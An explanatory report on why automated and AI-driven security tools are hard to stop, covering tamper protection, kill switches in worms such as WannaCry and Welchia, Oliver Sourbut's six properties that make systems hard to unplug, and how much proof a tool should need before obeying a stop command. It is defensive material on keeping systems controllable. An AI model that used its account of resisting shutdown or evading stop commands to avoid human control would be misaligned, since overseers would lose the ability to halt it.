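# Why automated and AI security tools can be hard to switch off, and how to keep them controllable

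## How automated security tools work and what they control

Security tools are programs that detect attacks on an organisation's computers, networks and websites. Many also respond to attacks by blocking traffic, cutting a machine off from the network or disabling an employee's account. Organisations give software this power because attackers work at night and at weekends, and because the tools produce more warnings than people can read. But a tool can mistake ordinary work for an attack and block it, in which case somebody has to stop the tool.

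Automated security tools can be hard to switch off. Vendors design them to withstand intruders who try to disable them, and the same defences hinder administrators. Organisations also come to rely on a tool, so switching it off leaves them exposed to attack. The console staff use to stop a tool may depend on a network or login service that the tool has just blocked. Some tools act within seconds, before anyone has reviewed the action.

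Many automated security tools follow fixed rules and run prepared scripts. Some use machine learning, in which engineers fit a statistical model to past examples. A smaller number are AI agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines these as systems in which a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, plans, calls on other software, observes the result and adjusts its next step.

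### From a suspicious event to a response

Suppose an employee opens an emailed invoice on a work laptop. The word processor then starts a command shell, which downloads a program from an unfamiliar address. The laptop has an endpoint agent, security software that monitors the machine and can block programs or disconnect it from the network. (This use of "agent" predates AI agents and is unrelated to them.) The agent records which program started which, under whose account, and what address the shell contacted.

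The endpoint agent then assesses the behaviour. A rule may match the pattern outright, since word processors rarely need to start command shells. A machine-learning model instead produces a number for how closely the behaviour resembles past attacks. If the result is suspicious enough, the agent can kill the new program immediately, without consulting anything outside the laptop. It also sends a record to a central platform, which gathers similar records from firewalls, login systems and cloud services and looks for connections among them. The platform might find that the same account logged in twenty minutes earlier from another continent, a pattern practitioners call an "impossible traveller". Either event alone could be innocent, but the two together are much more suspicious.

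The platform passes its alerts to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports that some large enterprises' platforms take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Hundreds or thousands of detection rules reduce these events to roughly hundreds or thousands of alerts per shift. First-tier analysts sort the alerts, a second tier investigates the serious ones, and a third hunts for intruders the alerts have not revealed.

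The response is often a playbook, a prepared sequence of steps that software can run with or without approval. For the laptop, it might isolate the machine, disable the account, delete the email from other inboxes and open a ticket. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) notes that playbooks can run in dedicated orchestration software or in the endpoint product itself. An organisation may therefore have more than one system that can issue an isolation command. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) likens playbooks to procedural checklists and points out that they change low-level settings without encoding the analysts' purpose. A playbook written for office laptops will also isolate a payment server if the same alert fires there, unless its writer added an exception.

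An AI agent can replace the checklist or do preparatory work for it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts monitoring based on fixed thresholds with agentic monitoring, which retains context between events, widens the search to related users and machines, and fetches more logs when an initial detection warrants it. In the invoice case, an agent might check whether the employee is travelling and which other laptops received the email, then propose isolation or carry it out. Because the agent chooses its steps as it goes, an administrator cannot read them in advance, as they could with a playbook.

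A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look malicious. It sits between the visitor and the site, so it must allow or block each request before the site can answer, usually within milliseconds. Nobody could approve these decisions one at a time, so people control a WAF by writing and withdrawing its rules.

### Kernel access and constant updates

Many endpoint agents run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and devices and has power over every other program. Vumetric's *Post-CrowdStrike, Microsoft to discourage use of kernel drivers by security tools* (2024) reports the reasons given by David Weston, Microsoft's vice-president for operating-system security. Kernel drivers, which are software that runs in the kernel, can perform better than ordinary programs, give the security product a fuller view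 of the machine, and resist tampering. An intruder with administrator rights can easily shut down an ordinary program but has more difficulty shutting down a kernel driver.

Weston also noted a drawback, which is that options for containment and recovery are limited in the kernel. When an ordinary program crashes, the operating system closes it and keeps running, but a kernel driver crash usually takes down the whole machine. If the machine then cannot start, it cannot receive a correction over the network.

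An endpoint agent's program code changes fairly slowly, in versions that administrators can test before installing. Its detection content changes much faster. This content includes the rules, file signatures and hostile addresses that the agent uses to detect threats, and it goes out of date quickly because attackers can alter a file or move to a new address within hours. Vendors therefore send out new content many times a day, often directly to every customer's machines. Although this content is data, it affects how privileged code behaves, so a faulty content update can do as much harm as a faulty program. One such update triggered the worldwide crash of Windows machines running CrowdStrike's endpoint agent in July 2024.

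### Where the controls sit

The working parts of a security tool are the endpoint agents that run on laptops and the WAF servers that handle requests. People configure and command them through the control plane, which consists of the web console, the login service in front of it, the policy store, and the channel that carries commands and updates to the machines. The working parts and the control plane can fail separately. If the console goes down, endpoint agents generally keep enforcing the last policy they received, which is useful during an attack but a problem when an administrator needs to change a faulty policy.

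When an endpoint agent isolates a laptop, it typically cuts every network connection except the one to its own control plane, so that an analyst can later release the laptop remotely. To do that, the analyst has to log in to the console, which sends the command through the vendor's cloud service and across the network to the laptop, where the agent must still be working well enough to carry it out. If any of these steps fails, the laptop stays isolated until someone gets to it in person.

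### What a mistaken response costs

Response actions differ greatly in how much harm they do when the tool is wrong. The table lists them from least to most harmful.

| Action | What the tool does | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notifies an analyst | A few minutes of attention; in bulk, real attacks that analysts overlook |
| Throttle | Slows traffic from one source or caps its requests | Poor service for legitimate users until the limit lifts |
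| Isolate | Cuts a machine off from the network | One person's work, or everyone's who uses the machine if it is a server |
| Disable an account | Refuses a login on every system | All of a person's email, files and applications at once; scheduled jobs that use the account fail |
| Change policy | Alters a rule that governs many machines, users or requests | Disruption for everyone under the policy, perhaps including the administrators who would reverse it |

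The ranking holds only for typical targets. Isolating the server that handles all logins does far more harm than disabling a trainee's account. Practitioners also disagree about the ranking. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. One analyst considered automated response with language models too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, and that wrongly locking an account mattered little because an administrator could unlock it the next day. That is reasonable for an office worker, but much less so for a hospital doctor on a night shift or for the administrator who would have to unlock the account.

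Mistakes are common even with good software because real attacks are rare among alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would include one real attack. A hypothetical model that flags 99% of attacks and only 1% of harmless alerts would almost certainly flag that attack, along with about 100 harmless alerts. If a flag only moves an alert up the queue, this is a very good result, since the analyst has about 101 alerts to read instead of 10,000. If each flag isolates a machine, up to a hundred people lose their network connection to stop one intruder. To make only one wrongful isolation for each correct one, the model would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 harmless alerts.

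Lack of local knowledge makes this worse. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. The false alerts were a nuisance, but if they had triggered automatic isolation, they could have cut off the backup system every night.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares human review with automatic response in a simulation of 73 attack cases over two days. When a human reviewed every alert, the simulated SOC contained 32 cases, at a median of 28.7 minutes each, and needed 76 reviews a day. Under the automatic policy, software immediately isolated anything a language model classified as malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed anything it classified as benign, and left the rest to a person. The median fell to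 8.9 minutes and the reviews to 6 a day. But the SOC contained only 17 cases, and 2 of its 16 automatic actions a day hit harmless targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the threshold to 95% still left 1.3 wrongful actions a day out of 14. Part of the saving in labour came from closing alerts that belonged to real attacks. The simulation cannot show how large these effects would be in a live SOC with a different model and real analysts.

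### How much autonomy organisations have deployed

Shahriar and colleagues sort security systems into four levels. At Level 0, the software only recommends. At Level 1, it assists a human operator. At Level 2, it carries out parts of a workflow but needs approval at critical points. At Level 3, it plans and acts from end to end with little or no human involvement. The levels measure the software's authority, not its skill. A Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person must approve an action first, so an organisation can move from one to the other by changing a setting.

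The most direct figures on current practice come from Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). In that survey, 14% of security professionals said that AI in their security operations center could act independently, including taking some remedial actions. Another 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations. These figures call for caution because Darktrace sells AI for this purpose and because answers differed by role. Chief information security officers were twice as likely to report independent action as threat analysts, who work closer to the tools (18% versus 9%). Two-thirds of respondents said they used "agentic AI", although Darktrace suspects that some of them misidentify the types of AI they have.

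*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, found that 78% of 536 respondents were using AI for security. Of those users, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight, and 27% as mature production. Automated incident response was among the uses that 39% reported, so much of what people call automated response probably still runs under supervision. These shares may well be higher than those across all organisations, because every respondent's employer was already using AI or planning to. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which surveyed 444 people in security operations, similarly found that 79% used AI or machine learning but only 36% had made it part of a defined SOC workflow, and for many of the rest it is a tool that individual analysts consult.

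Most of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed preferred assistance to automation for sorting alerts. The exceptions tended to be managers facing very large volumes. One, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language model for parts of incident response, including triage of impossible-traveller alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a more typical arrangement. Researchers spent about fourteen months inside a large university's SOC and built an AI companion that its analysts, most of them students, used while working on live tickets.

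Defensive research prototypes are hardly more autonomous. Shahriar and colleagues placed five of the 35 defensive systems they found in the literature at Level 3, while the other 30 kept some form of human approval. Of 47 offensive systems, which probe networks for weaknesses, 39 were at Level 3. The defensive systems that could execute actions were generally limited to low-risk tasks, such as handling alerts or running a predefined fix. Shahriar and colleagues attribute this caution to the operational consequences of quarantining machines or cutting connections, and see it as a deliberate choice more than a lack of ability. Their count covers what researchers build, which may differ from what companies run. A Level 3 system also doesn't necessarily control any machines, since the example they name analyses threat intelligence.

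There is less evidence about governments. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that every publicly disclosed defensive AI system they found in government use detects threats and alerts an analyst, who keeps authority over each action. Their examples include threat-hunting tools at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They make this point only in passing, in a paper about offensive weapons, and it cannot cover systems that governments keep secret.

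All of these figures cover only AI, so they leave out most of the software that already acts without human approval. A WAF blocks requests using fixed rules, and an endpoint agent stops programs whose signatures are on a list. Few survey respondents would count either as AI acting independently. Some products do more by default. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, for example, can isolate machines and disable accounts before an analyst has seen the alert. An organisation could truthfully report that a human approves everything its AI does and still have thousands of automatic blocks in force at any moment.

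## What counts as switching a security tool off

When an administrator orders a security tool switched off, the blocks it has already imposed may stay in place. "Off" can mean at least seven things, and an organisation may achieve one without the others.

| Meaning of "off" | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new actions | The tool carries out no further responses | Monitoring, alerts and every block already in force |
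| Reduce authority | The tool no longer acts without approval, or acts on fewer machines | Recommendations, and any action that a person approves |
| Disable one feature | One rule, model or playbook | Everything else in the product |
| Cut access to a model or credentials | An AI agent can no longer query its language model, or log in to the systems it acts on | The agent's own process, any fixed rules it falls back on, and login sessions already open |
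| End the process everywhere | Every running copy | The installed files, which may start again at the next reboot |
| Uninstall | The software leaves the machine | Changes the tool made to other systems |
| Undo past actions | Isolations, account locks and blocks | The tool itself, which may repeat the same actions |

The order of these steps can matter as much as the choice of step. Suppose a faulty playbook has isolated a payment server. Pausing the tool prevents the next wrongful isolation but leaves the server offline. If an administrator reconnects the server without pausing the tool, the same alert may isolate it again. Uninstalling the endpoint agent first can be worse, because it can then no longer release the server remotely, and someone may have to repair the network settings by hand. Some actions can't be undone, such as turning away a customer who then buys elsewhere.

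A workable definition is that a tool is off, for a given purpose, when no copy of it can take the actions someone needs to prevent, and when it will not resume them without a deliberate decision. Repairing any damage is a separate task that often takes longer.

### Five measures of a stop

*Time taken* runs from the order to stop until the tool's last unwanted action, which may come well after the console shows the tool as disabled. *Share of copies reached* is the number of copies that stopped divided by the number that were running, so calculating it requires an accurate list of where the tool runs. *Effects left behind* are the isolations, deletions and crashed machines that remain after the tool stops. *Cost* includes staff time, lost business and any attacks that succeed while the tool is off. A tool *stays stopped* if no reboot, automatic update or restored connection starts it again.

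A hypothetical company has 10,000 laptops, and a faulty rule has isolated 400 of them. An administrator withdraws the rule, and 9,700 laptops (97%) receive the change within a minute. The other 300 are switched off. The 400 laptops are still isolated after the rule is withdrawn, and if remote release fails and a technician needs 15 minutes for each, recovery takes 100 hours of work. The 300 laptops that were off still hold the old rule, and some of them may lose their connection the next morning unless their agents fetch the new policy before applying the stored one.

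### Three worms and how they stopped

Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are a hard case for this definition because ending any one copy achieves almost nothing. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe some of the earliest, which they built to use idle computers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 machines shared one network. Each copy, or segment, regularly sent its status to the others. If a segment stopped reporting for long enough, the rest treated it as dead, and one of them found an idle machine and loaded a replacement. To exercise this replacement mechanism, Shoch and Hupp gave one version a timer that ended each segment after a random interval but did not end the worm as a whole.

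One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted. Each new machine crashed as soon as the program started on it, so the worm remained short of segments and kept spreading to more machines. Nobody could tell which machines were still running it, and some were in locked rooms. But Shoch and Hupp had prepared an emergency stop. A separate control program sent a special packet across the network instructing every running worm to stop what it was doing, and all worm activity ceased.

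The packet reached every active segment, including those behind locked doors, but it left 100 crashed machines around the building. Nobody could restart them over the network, so someone had to restart each one in person. Cutting the network would have been a poor substitute for the packet. If a broken link separated the two segments of a worm, each would start a replacement for the other, and there would be four segments when the link returned. Shoch and Hupp later added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past set limits.

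Welchia, which some vendors called Nachi, came closer to being a security tool. The security company F-Secure dates the first reports of it to 18 August 2003. It entered Windows machines through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, which had appeared a week earlier. According to the UC Davis notice to computer users *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*, it tried to remove Blaster and then install Microsoft's patch for the flaw. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, doubt that its author meant well. They point out that Welchia also opened a backdoor on each machine, and they think the patching served to keep competitors out.

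Welchia's search for new machines did serious harm, whatever the intent. Weaver and Ellis blame a faulty scanner that flooded local networks with test messages, and judge that Welchia disrupted networks far more than Blaster did. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia slowed web services on 50,000 US Navy computers almost to a halt. In a statement carried by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, the security company Symantec said the traffic was preventing administrators from cleaning up Blaster infections, which Welchia was supposedly removing.

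Welchia's author also gave the worm an expiry date, so that it stopped working once a computer's clock reached 2004. *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (Van Dussen, 2004), a message to a network operators' mailing list, estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of infected machines by then, and that the rest lost the worm when they rebooted in January. *Nachi* (Lewinski, 2004), a message to the same list, reported that the worm had made up about half of all incoming traffic flows on one network, and that the relevant traffic had since fallen back to its earlier level. These are only two operators' impressions, but they agree. The expiry date worked on neglected machines that months of cleaning had missed, because it needed no message from outside. However, it came more than four months after the outbreak, and nobody could bring it forward.

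Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management as the controllable alternative. Administrators install a small program on the machines they run and send patches through it only to those machines. They can therefore count how many copies of the program a command has reached, which nobody could do with Welchia.

The third case is WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017, encrypting people's files and demanding payment. When the original program started, it first tried to contact a long, meaningless web domain. This check was its kill switch. If the connection succeeded, the program exited, which prevented both the encryption and the spread. If the connection failed, it installed itself, encrypted files and attacked other machines. A common summary is that the kill switch stopped the encryption but not the spread, and Marcus Hutchins, who activated the switch and writes as MalwareTech,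 uses much the same words in *Machine Speed is a lie*. That summary fits the whole family of WannaCry programs, including later altered copies, but not the original.

Hutchins found the switch by accident. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) recounts that he noticed nobody owned the domain and registered it to track infections. An employee then examined the code and reported, wrongly, that the registration had set off the encryption. Hutchins ran the program with the domain reachable, and nothing happened. When he made the domain unreachable from the test machine and ran the program again, it encrypted the files. He suspects that the malware's author meant the check as a way to avoid study. Some of the sealed-off systems on which researchers run malware answer every web request, so a reply from an unregistered domain would reveal that the program was running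 on such a system.

Attacks continued partly because the program made its check only when it started, so a copy that was already running could go on attacking others for up to 24 hours. The check also failed wherever a network could not reach the domain. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, which ran the domain, warns that some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked it, unwittingly putting machines at greater risk. SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, advised administrators to keep the domain reachable, because a filter that blocked it as suspicious would have disabled the off switch.

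The other limit was that anyone could edit the check out of the program. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie analysed 5.1 million detections that the security company Sophos recorded in the last three months of 2018. Only 40 were of the original file. Sophos obtained 2,725 altered versions, which made up 97.8% of the detections. All of them bypassed the switch, but they also contained a damaged copy of the encryption component, so they spread without locking anyone's files. The most common version appeared two days after the outbreak began.

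The original had not disappeared, however. Mackenzie quotes one of the researchers behind the domain as saying the switch prevented about 60 million detonations in June 2019. That is hard to reconcile with 40 sightings in three months, unless the original survived mostly on networks without Sophos software. Kryptos Logic had already counted about 900 million thwarted attacks by December 2017, according to its *WannaCry* (2017), a year-end report with the same main title as its earlier one. In each attack, the program broke in, found the domain and exited.

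The switch was cheap and took effect within hours, but it did not repair the machines that WannaCry had already encrypted, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stressed in a statement quoted in eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains*. Defenders also had to keep the domain's servers running while attackers flooded them with traffic. If the servers had failed, new infections would have begun encrypting and spreading again.

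### Impossible, costly and frightening stops

People call a system unstoppable in three different situations. In the strict case, nobody has a method that works in the time available. Whether a system can be stopped always depends on the method. Nobody at Xerox could switch off the machines in the locked rooms by hand that morning, but a network packet could reach them.

In other cases there is a way to stop the tool, but using it severely disrupts services that people depend on. According to a CNN report that Richard M. Smith copied to a security mailing list, the US State Department shut down its unclassified network for nine hours to remove Welchia. IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* quotes a spokesperson who said that the department's own precautions, not the worm, had interrupted the system for checking visa applicants' names. Officials issued no visas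 until they could run the checks.

Sometimes a method exists but nobody dares to use it, because its effects are uncertain or because whoever gives the order will take the blame. Earlier patches had caused trouble, so the Navy spent a month testing the one that would have kept Welchia out, and the worm arrived in the week of the planned rollout. "We were erring on the side of caution," a Navy captain told Route Fifty. The Navy was hesitating over a patch, but an administrator who has never tried a tool's off switch faces the same choice. Hutchins's scare is another example, since anyone who had heard the employee's mistaken report before registering the domain might sensibly have left it unregistered.

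One can tell these situations apart by asking whether the tool would stop if an authorised person gave the order and accepted the consequences. If it would not, engineers have to build a better way to stop it. If it would, but the consequences would be serious, the organisation needs something to cover for the tool while it is off. If nobody knows what the consequences would be or who may accept them, the organisation needs rehearsals and a named decision-maker. An organisation that is afraid to switch a tool off may eventually be unable to, because a switch that nobody has tried for years may no longer work.

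### Sourbut's six properties

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut has listed six properties that make a system hard to unplug. He sets aside whether the system has a motive to avoid shutdown, so his list suits security tools such as firewalls, which can be hard to stop even though they have no motives.

- **Rapidity**: the system gains power faster than people can react.
- **Imperceptibility**: people do not notice its power or its harmful effects in time.
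- **Robustness**: the system has spare parts and copies, so it has no single point of failure to attack.
- **Dependence**: stopping the system would damage other things that people value, and those people may resist.
- **Defence**: the system can act against attempts to stop it, or deter them. Sourbut's examples include weapons, propaganda and legal protection.
- **Expansionism**: the system copies itself or grows, which often gives rise to the other properties.

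Each property comes in degrees, and enough of any one can make a system hard to unplug.

Robustness and dependence apply directly to security tools. An endpoint agent runs on thousands of machines and typically keeps working when its console fails, and an organisation without other defences takes a serious risk by removing it. Rapidity applies in a modified sense. A web application firewall does not grow more powerful by itself, but a bad rule can turn away a site's customers within seconds. Imperceptibility can make this worse, because the security team sees a rising count of blocked attacks when customers are getting an error page.

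Defence applies only narrowly, because many tools resist being disabled but do not retaliate or lobby. Expansionism hardly applies, because administrators normally decide where a tool runs. The nearest equivalent is an automatic installer that reinstalls the tool on any machine where it is missing.

Sourbut is unsure how to counter robustness and mainly advises against building systems that people cannot unplug. Robustness is easier to counter in security tools, because the owner can build in a command that every copy obeys, as Shoch and Hupp did. But that command introduces its own weaknesses, which Sourbut's list does not cover. A tool with thousands of redundant copies may have an off switch that depends on one login service, and the route from the switch to the copies may be too complicated for anyone to predict.

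### The argument that stopping gets harder

Together, these causes support a general argument about security tools:

1. A security tool must resist attackers who try to stop it.
2. The same resistance hinders the people who operate it.
3. The more an organisation relies on a tool, the more it costs to stop.
4. A tool's controls often share parts, such as networks and login services, with the systems they control.
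5. Complexity makes it hard to predict whether a stop will work.
6. The faster a tool acts, the less time people have to intervene.
7. Therefore, as these conditions strengthen, the ability to stop a tool declines unless engineers build and maintain the means of stopping it separately.

Weaver and Ellis describe it as common for malicious code to disable security tools. If intruders rarely did this, the first premise would be false. The second premise is easier to challenge. It would be false of any tool that authorised staff could stop as quickly and completely with its protections on as with them off, even during an outage. Such a tool is difficult to design because an intruder with a stolen password looks like an administrator. Designers also can't simply make a tool shut down when it loses contact with its console, because an intruder could then disable it by cutting the connection.

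An organisation could refute the third premise in its own case by switching off a tool for a day and finding that other defences covered the gap. An organisation that treats its SOC as a replacement for good underlying security, which Hutchins says is common, would probably find that they didn't. The fourth premise needs checking for each tool. If staff can still stop a tool after losing the main network and the usual login service, the premise does not hold for that tool, or at least not for its dependence on those two systems.

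The fifth premise would be weaker if rehearsed stops worked just as well in real incidents, however complicated the tool. The Xerox packet is modest evidence against the premise, since it halted a worm whose behaviour Shoch and Hupp never fully explained. This suggests that a simple stop can work on a program nobody understands. The sixth premise follows almost from arithmetic alone, but it matters less if people can easily reverse a tool's actions, or if another program enforces limits as fast as the tool acts, as the worm watcher did.

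Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because central management can make tools easier to switch off. One console can now command thousands of machines that technicians would once have had to visit. The conclusion holds only if the six pressures outweigh that gain. It would be wrong if, without any dedicated work, stops remained as quick, complete and lasting as before while tools became faster and better protected. WannaCry is a partial counterexample, because its kill switch halted a worldwide outbreak even though its author probably never intended it as one. But Kryptos Logic had to defend the switch's domain from the first days, and within two days someone had produced a copy of WannaCry that ignored it.

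## Tamper protection: a lock against attackers that also binds administrators

A Windows administrator can normally stop any service (a program that runs in the background). Microsoft (2017) explained on a developer blog that ordinary users cannot stop services by default, and that a service cannot defend itself against administrators because they already control the machine.

Security tools are an exception, because an intruder often holds administrator rights too. If those rights were enough to switch off the endpoint agent, the agent would be useless in the most serious attacks. Vendors therefore add tamper protection, which stops people and programs from disabling or reconfiguring a tool without authority. Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection* notes that an attempt to change these settings is typically a sign of a larger attack.

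Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services* describes how, since Windows 8.1, a vendor can start its anti-malware program as a protected service. No ordinary program can stop this service, even with administrator rights. The service has to stop itself, for example when the vendor's installer signals it to before an update. It also has to lift its own protection before it can be removed. Microsoft tells vendors to make sure that only trusted callers can stop the service, since otherwise the protection would be pointless.

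Windows cannot offer the same immunity to every program. *How can I make sure the anti-malware software doesn’t terminate my custom* (Raymond, 2026) describes a customer who wanted to keep anti-malware software from terminating an important service. Raymond, a Microsoft engineer, replied that this was impossible because malware would use any such immunity too. The customer could only ask the anti-malware vendor for an exemption, and malware might then pose as the exempt program. A security tool can therefore stop almost anything on the machine but is itself very hard to stop.

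ADMIN Magazine reports that Microsoft does not regard the line between an administrator and the kernel as a security boundary. Tamper protection makes interference harder to carry out and easier to notice, but a skilled intruder may still get past it, while an administrator who follows the official procedure always faces the full delay.

### How Microsoft Defender's lock works

Microsoft Defender Antivirus comes with Windows, and organisations manage it through a web portal. Tamper protection keeps its real-time scanning, behaviour monitoring, cloud protection and updates switched on. It also locks Defender's automatic actions against threats, so an administrator at the machine cannot limit Defender to reporting what it finds. In some set-ups it locks exclusions too, which are the files and programs that Defender skips.

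Microsoft warns that changes to a locked setting can appear to succeed even when tamper protection has blocked them. Defender also ignores changes to locked settings that arrive through Group Policy, the standard Windows system for sending settings to many machines. Without these blocks, an intruder with a stolen administrator account could change the settings directly or through Group Policy. But an administrator trying to stop a faulty tool could easily believe that a blocked change had worked, so they need to check the setting afterwards.

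According to Microsoft, a person needs a role such as Global Administrator or Security Administrator to turn tamper protection on or off for the whole organisation in the portal, and new deployments have it on by default. Administrators can also exempt particular devices through Intune, Microsoft's device management service. On home computers, according to Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection*, an administrator can still change the settings by hand in the Windows Security app, but other programs cannot.

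For a problem on a single work computer, Microsoft recommends a temporary exception called troubleshooting mode instead of turning the protection off. Suppose Defender keeps blocking a hospital's new prescription program. Microsoft's current documentation gives this procedure:

1. Someone with permission to manage security settings logs in to the portal and turns on troubleshooting mode for that computer. Local administrator rights are not enough.
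2. The command can take up to 15 minutes to become active.
3. A local administrator can then change settings that are normally locked, including tamper protection itself, but still cannot turn off or uninstall Defender Antivirus.
4. After four hours the mode ends automatically, and the locked settings return to their earlier values.

The computer records its settings before the session and just before it ends, and keeps these records and the logs until an administrator collects them. Each device can spend at most eight hours a day in the mode, and nobody can raise that limit.

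Troubleshooting mode helps find the cause of a problem, but a lasting fix requires a change to central policy. If the hospital's administrator finds that behaviour monitoring is blocking the program, the block will return after four hours unless someone changes the policy. A new policy that reaches the computer during the session takes effect only when the session ends. Organisations that use Group Policy must turn tamper protection off, change the setting and turn the protection on again. Microsoft warns that this poses security risks and does not work on devices that are offline while the protection is off.

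Removing a device from central management in Defender for Endpoint, the business service behind the portal, does not turn off tamper protection either. It is on by default on any unmanaged machine.

Tamper protection also stops other security products from disabling Defender, even products the organisation chose and installed itself. Broadcom's Symantec endpoint agent has a setting that lets it run alongside Defender. When an administrator turns that setting off, the agent is supposed to disable Defender. Broadcom's *Windows Defender is not disabled when turning off coexistence mode* explains that the agent cannot do this while Defender's tamper protection is on, so the administrator must either turn off the protection first or disable Defender manually.

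Tamper protection hinders authorised staff, at least in Defender. The delay is modest while the portal works, since an administrator with the right permission waits at most about 15 minutes. If the portal is unavailable, nobody can start troubleshooting mode.

### Sophos's device passwords

Sophos, another security vendor, uses passwords. According to Sophos' *Tamper Protection*, a local administrator without the password cannot change the main scanning and web protection settings, turn off tamper protection or uninstall the agent. Each device has its own password, so a stolen password unlocks only one machine.

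According to Sophos' *Turn off Tamper Protection*, an administrator can look up the password in the central console, enter it on the device and override central policy for up to four hours. The protection then turns back on automatically. Sophos' *Settings* adds that the administrator can end the override early.

Sophos's scheme differs from Microsoft's mainly in how the authorisation reaches the machine. Microsoft's portal sends it over the network, whereas a person can carry a Sophos password on paper or read it out over the telephone, so the password also works on a laptop that has lost its connection. Avanet's *Disable Sophos Fusion Tamper Protection safely*, a reseller's guide, recommends the local override for this situation if somebody has already retrieved the password. It adds that a device applies no new central policies during the override. CrowdStrike's comparable scheme uses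 a token, which Dell's *How to Manage the CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor Maintenance Token* says protects the agent from unauthorised removal.

### When should a tool obey a stop command?

Both vendors' tools must determine whether a stop command comes from an authorised person or an intruder. A tool can wrongly accept an intruder's command or reject an authorised person's, so how much proof it should require depends on the harm each mistake would cause.

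Let *p* be the probability that the command is genuine, *G* the harm avoided by obeying a genuine command, and *L* the harm from obeying a forged one. Obeying avoids harm *G* with probability *p* and causes harm *L* with probability 1 − *p*. It is better than refusing, on average, when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a tool has wrongly blocked a payroll server. Stopping the tool would save £50,000, but obeying a forged command would let an intruder do £2 million of damage. All figures in this example are invented. The tool should obey only if the probability that the command is genuine is at least 2,000,000 / 2,050,000, or about 97.6%. That means at least 40 genuine commands like this one for every forged one.

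The threshold moves a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation (invented figures) | *G* | *L* | Obey if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll server blocked; the command disables the tool everywhere | £50,000 | £2 million | 97.6% |
| Payroll server blocked; the command disables the tool on that server only | £50,000 | £100,000 | 66.7% |
| Tool has halted all the company's sales; the command disables it everywhere | £2 million | £2 million | 50% |

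A tool should require less proof for a narrow command than for a sweeping one, which supports unlocking one device at a time. It should also require less proof when the tool itself is causing great harm. But a tool can hardly apply that second rule by itself, because it counts its wrongful blocks as attacks prevented and so cannot estimate *G* well. People have to make that judgement in advance, when they decide which emergency methods the tool will accept.

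Strong authentication can make the threshold easy to reach. Suppose that nine out of ten stop commands come from staff, so the odds that a command is genuine start at 9 to 1. If staff pass a login check 99% of the time and intruders pass it 5% of the time, the odds for a command that passes rise to about 178 to 1, a probability of 99.4%. That is comfortably above the strictest threshold in the table. But if the check is a simple password and an intruder has stolen it, staff and intruder both pass and the odds stay at 9 to 1. That is a probability of 90%, which is too low for the first case.

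The objection is sound while the login service and the console are working. If either is down, genuine and forged commands both fail, so a failure doesn't indicate who sent the command. The tool then has to refuse everyone or accept some other proof.

On 29 May 2025, the management console of SentinelOne, which sells endpoint agents, went down after a software flaw deleted network routes inside the company's systems. SentinelOne (2025) reports that customers could not log in to the console for about six hours, and that programs that normally sent commands to its services could not reach them either. The endpoint agents kept working throughout, as designed. Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* (2025) adds that security teams could not see what the agents were blocking or take manual response actions. SentinelOne mentions no wrongful blocks that day, but customers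 could not have used the console to lift any, however strong their authentication.

Authentication also does little to detect an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. After an attack on the medical technology company Stryker on 11 March 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned organisations about attackers who misuse legitimate endpoint management software. It recommended phishing-resistant logins and a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* quotes similar advice from Microsoft to rely less on "trusted administrators".

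### Two-person approval

With two-person approval, an intruder needs two accounts instead of one. If an intruder had a 5% chance of controlling each account and the two chances were independent, the chance of controlling both would be 0.25%. The chances are rarely independent, though, because one phishing campaign can compromise both accounts.

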